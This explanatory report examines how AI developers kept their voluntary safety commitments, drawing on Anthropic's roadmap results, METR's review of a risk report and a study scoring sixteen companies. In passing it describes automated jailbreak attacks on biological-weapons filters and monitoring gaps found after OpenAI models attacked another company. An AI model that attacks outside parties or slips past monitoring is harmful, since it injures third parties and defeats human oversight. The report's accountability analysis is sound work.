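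Anthropic was probably late, though the term "public deployment" was vague enough to leave this disputed. It could mean access for the general public, which Mythos Preview never had. But in the model's system card, Anthropic cited the duty as its reason for updating the risk analysis, as if the limited release had triggered it.

A second duty covers models that Anthropic uses only internally. If such a model posed significantly greater risks, Anthropic had to publish within 30 days. Mythos Preview had been in internal use since February 24. Anthropic described the risk as very low but higher than before, so it is unclear whether the duty applied. In the current version of the rule, the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model meets the test. There is no deadline for that determination, so a slow decision could postpone publication without breaking the rule.

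Anthropic kept a related promise in full. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it said it would write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

### Results of the Roadmap

Anthropic can miss a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap without breaking a promise, but it must report the results. The table covers the goals that had an outcome by October 19, 2026. It uses the log that Anthropic (2026) keeps with the Roadmap and the goals' original wording from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

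| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29; Anthropic set no follow-up goal |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two under way by April 2 |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | July 1, 2026 | Logged as fulfilled on July 8 |
| Plan a simulated research environment with extreme security | May 15, moved to September 30, 2026 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
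| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Finished on time |
| Check that training matches Claude's Constitution, the published account of how Claude should behave | October 1, 2026 | Retired on October 19, partly unmet |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all bug-bounty participants | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 |

Anthropic compared an automated system's attacks on its biological-weapons filters with those made by outsiders in bounty programs between April and September. The test used eight questions on each of three generations of filters, for 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of them and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty programs had run for weeks or months.

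Anthropic designed and judged this comparison itself, and has promised a fuller account. The test covered only filters for biological weapons content, although the goal also included chemical weapons. Still, Anthropic had been only moderately confident of meeting the goal, so the target was not an easy one.

Anthropic did less well on the Constitution goal. It had planned to regularly check a sample of its training data and to test its alignment arguments thoroughly. It started the data checks but stopped running them routinely because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It also tested its arguments less extensively than planned. It retired the goal 18 days after the target date to think about which alignment goals work best. Stopping the routine data checks was reasonable, but the unfinished tests are clearly a shortfall, and the policy requires Anthropic to discuss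 them in its next Risk Report.

Anthropic postponed the secure research environment by four and a half months so that staff could work on more general security improvements, and it announced the delay ten days before the original deadline. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The delay looks like a real change of priorities.

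Anthropic is due to complete two larger goals by January 1, 2027: an automated system for investigating attacks, and comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development. The wider security improvements are due by July. Most of the goals Anthropic has finished so far were reports, plans and prototypes, so these three will be a harder test of whether it keeps its commitments.

### Outside checks on Anthropic

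Outside reviewers can check a company's assessment of its own work. Anthropic has had one section of one Risk Report publicly reviewed, which was more than its policy required. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. But METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this, and it relied partly on its own tests of the model.

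Anthropic had based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as evidence of low risk. Five employees first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic questioned them again. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly answered the question.

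METR expected Anthropic to correct that last statement, so the review had some effect. But the review was not fully independent, because METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted sensitive details. Anthropic did neither, and METR (2026) published the review on May 8. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

Nobody outside Anthropic reviewed the August report in the same way. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had gained the power in April to request a review, but did not use it. A review was not compulsory either, because Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic has since said that it meets its threshold for automated research, so the next report could be the first to require a full outside review, if the public version is heavily redacted.

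Anthropic asked a Claude model to review a draft of the August report and gave it access to internal documents and messages. The review described the section it covered as candid but in one place "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for removing an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these criticisms, but the review was done in 24 minutes by the company's own product, so it can't replace a review by an outsider.

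Anthropic's promise of a roughly annual procedural review is also impossible to check. The promise was already in version 2.2, from May 2025, so at least one review should have taken place since then. No result appears to be public, and Anthropic never promised to publish one.

### Sixteen companies and the White House pledge

Individual cases can mislead, because critics choose which ones to pursue. Wang and colleagues instead scored all 16 companies that had made the voluntary White House commitments, 15 of them in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments covered testing, sharing information, security, rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social risks and work on major problems such as climate change.

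The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, and agreed on about 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average was 53.3%.

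Scores varied widely between commitments. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, and eight companies scored zero on offering rewards for reporting flaws. Labelling of AI-generated content had the highest average, 92.2%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The average among companies that did make such models was 83.9%.

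Security for model weights had the lowest average score. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, and none got full marks. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the higher figure can't be right. With three indicators, the other five companies could have scored at most two-thirds each, so the average for all sixteen could be at most 20.8%.

A high score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers gave credit for any adequate step, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. And the study ends before most of the frameworks existed, so it measures whether companies kept an earlier, vaguer set of promises.

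### What outsiders can see

A zero in the White House study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. A company with excellent security could score zero because it kept the details secret from potential thieves. The pledge required public disclosure only for the commitment on reporting, so companies could fulfill most of the others without telling anyone.

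The same bias affects the whole record. Anyone could see how long Google took to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed that a setting had turned off filters for contractors, and Anthropic itself took eleven months to notice. The gaps in OpenAI's monitoring became known after its models had attacked another company. The known breaches therefore probably overrepresent late documents and underrepresent failed safeguards.

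Disclosing failures also makes a company look worse. Much of the evidence against Anthropic comes from its own reports, and much of the evidence against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex comes from that model's system card. A company that published neither kind of document would have fewer known failures. For example, the only failure listed here for xAI is late documents, which is little evidence about its safeguards.

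The Midas Project concludes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies seem to put releasing a model ahead of their commitments when the two conflict. The GPT-5.3-Codex case fits that pattern. But the group is a watchdog that looks for violations, so its list can't show how often companies delayed or restricted a model as they had promised.

Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify what evidence would show that a company had met it, and that companies publish that evidence so that others can check it. Anthropic has taken a step in that direction by publishing an overview of how it meets its voluntary commitments. But a company can report only the failures it has found. If Anthropic had written an overview in March 2026, it would have listed the biological filters among its safeguards, even though they were still switched off for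 the contractors.
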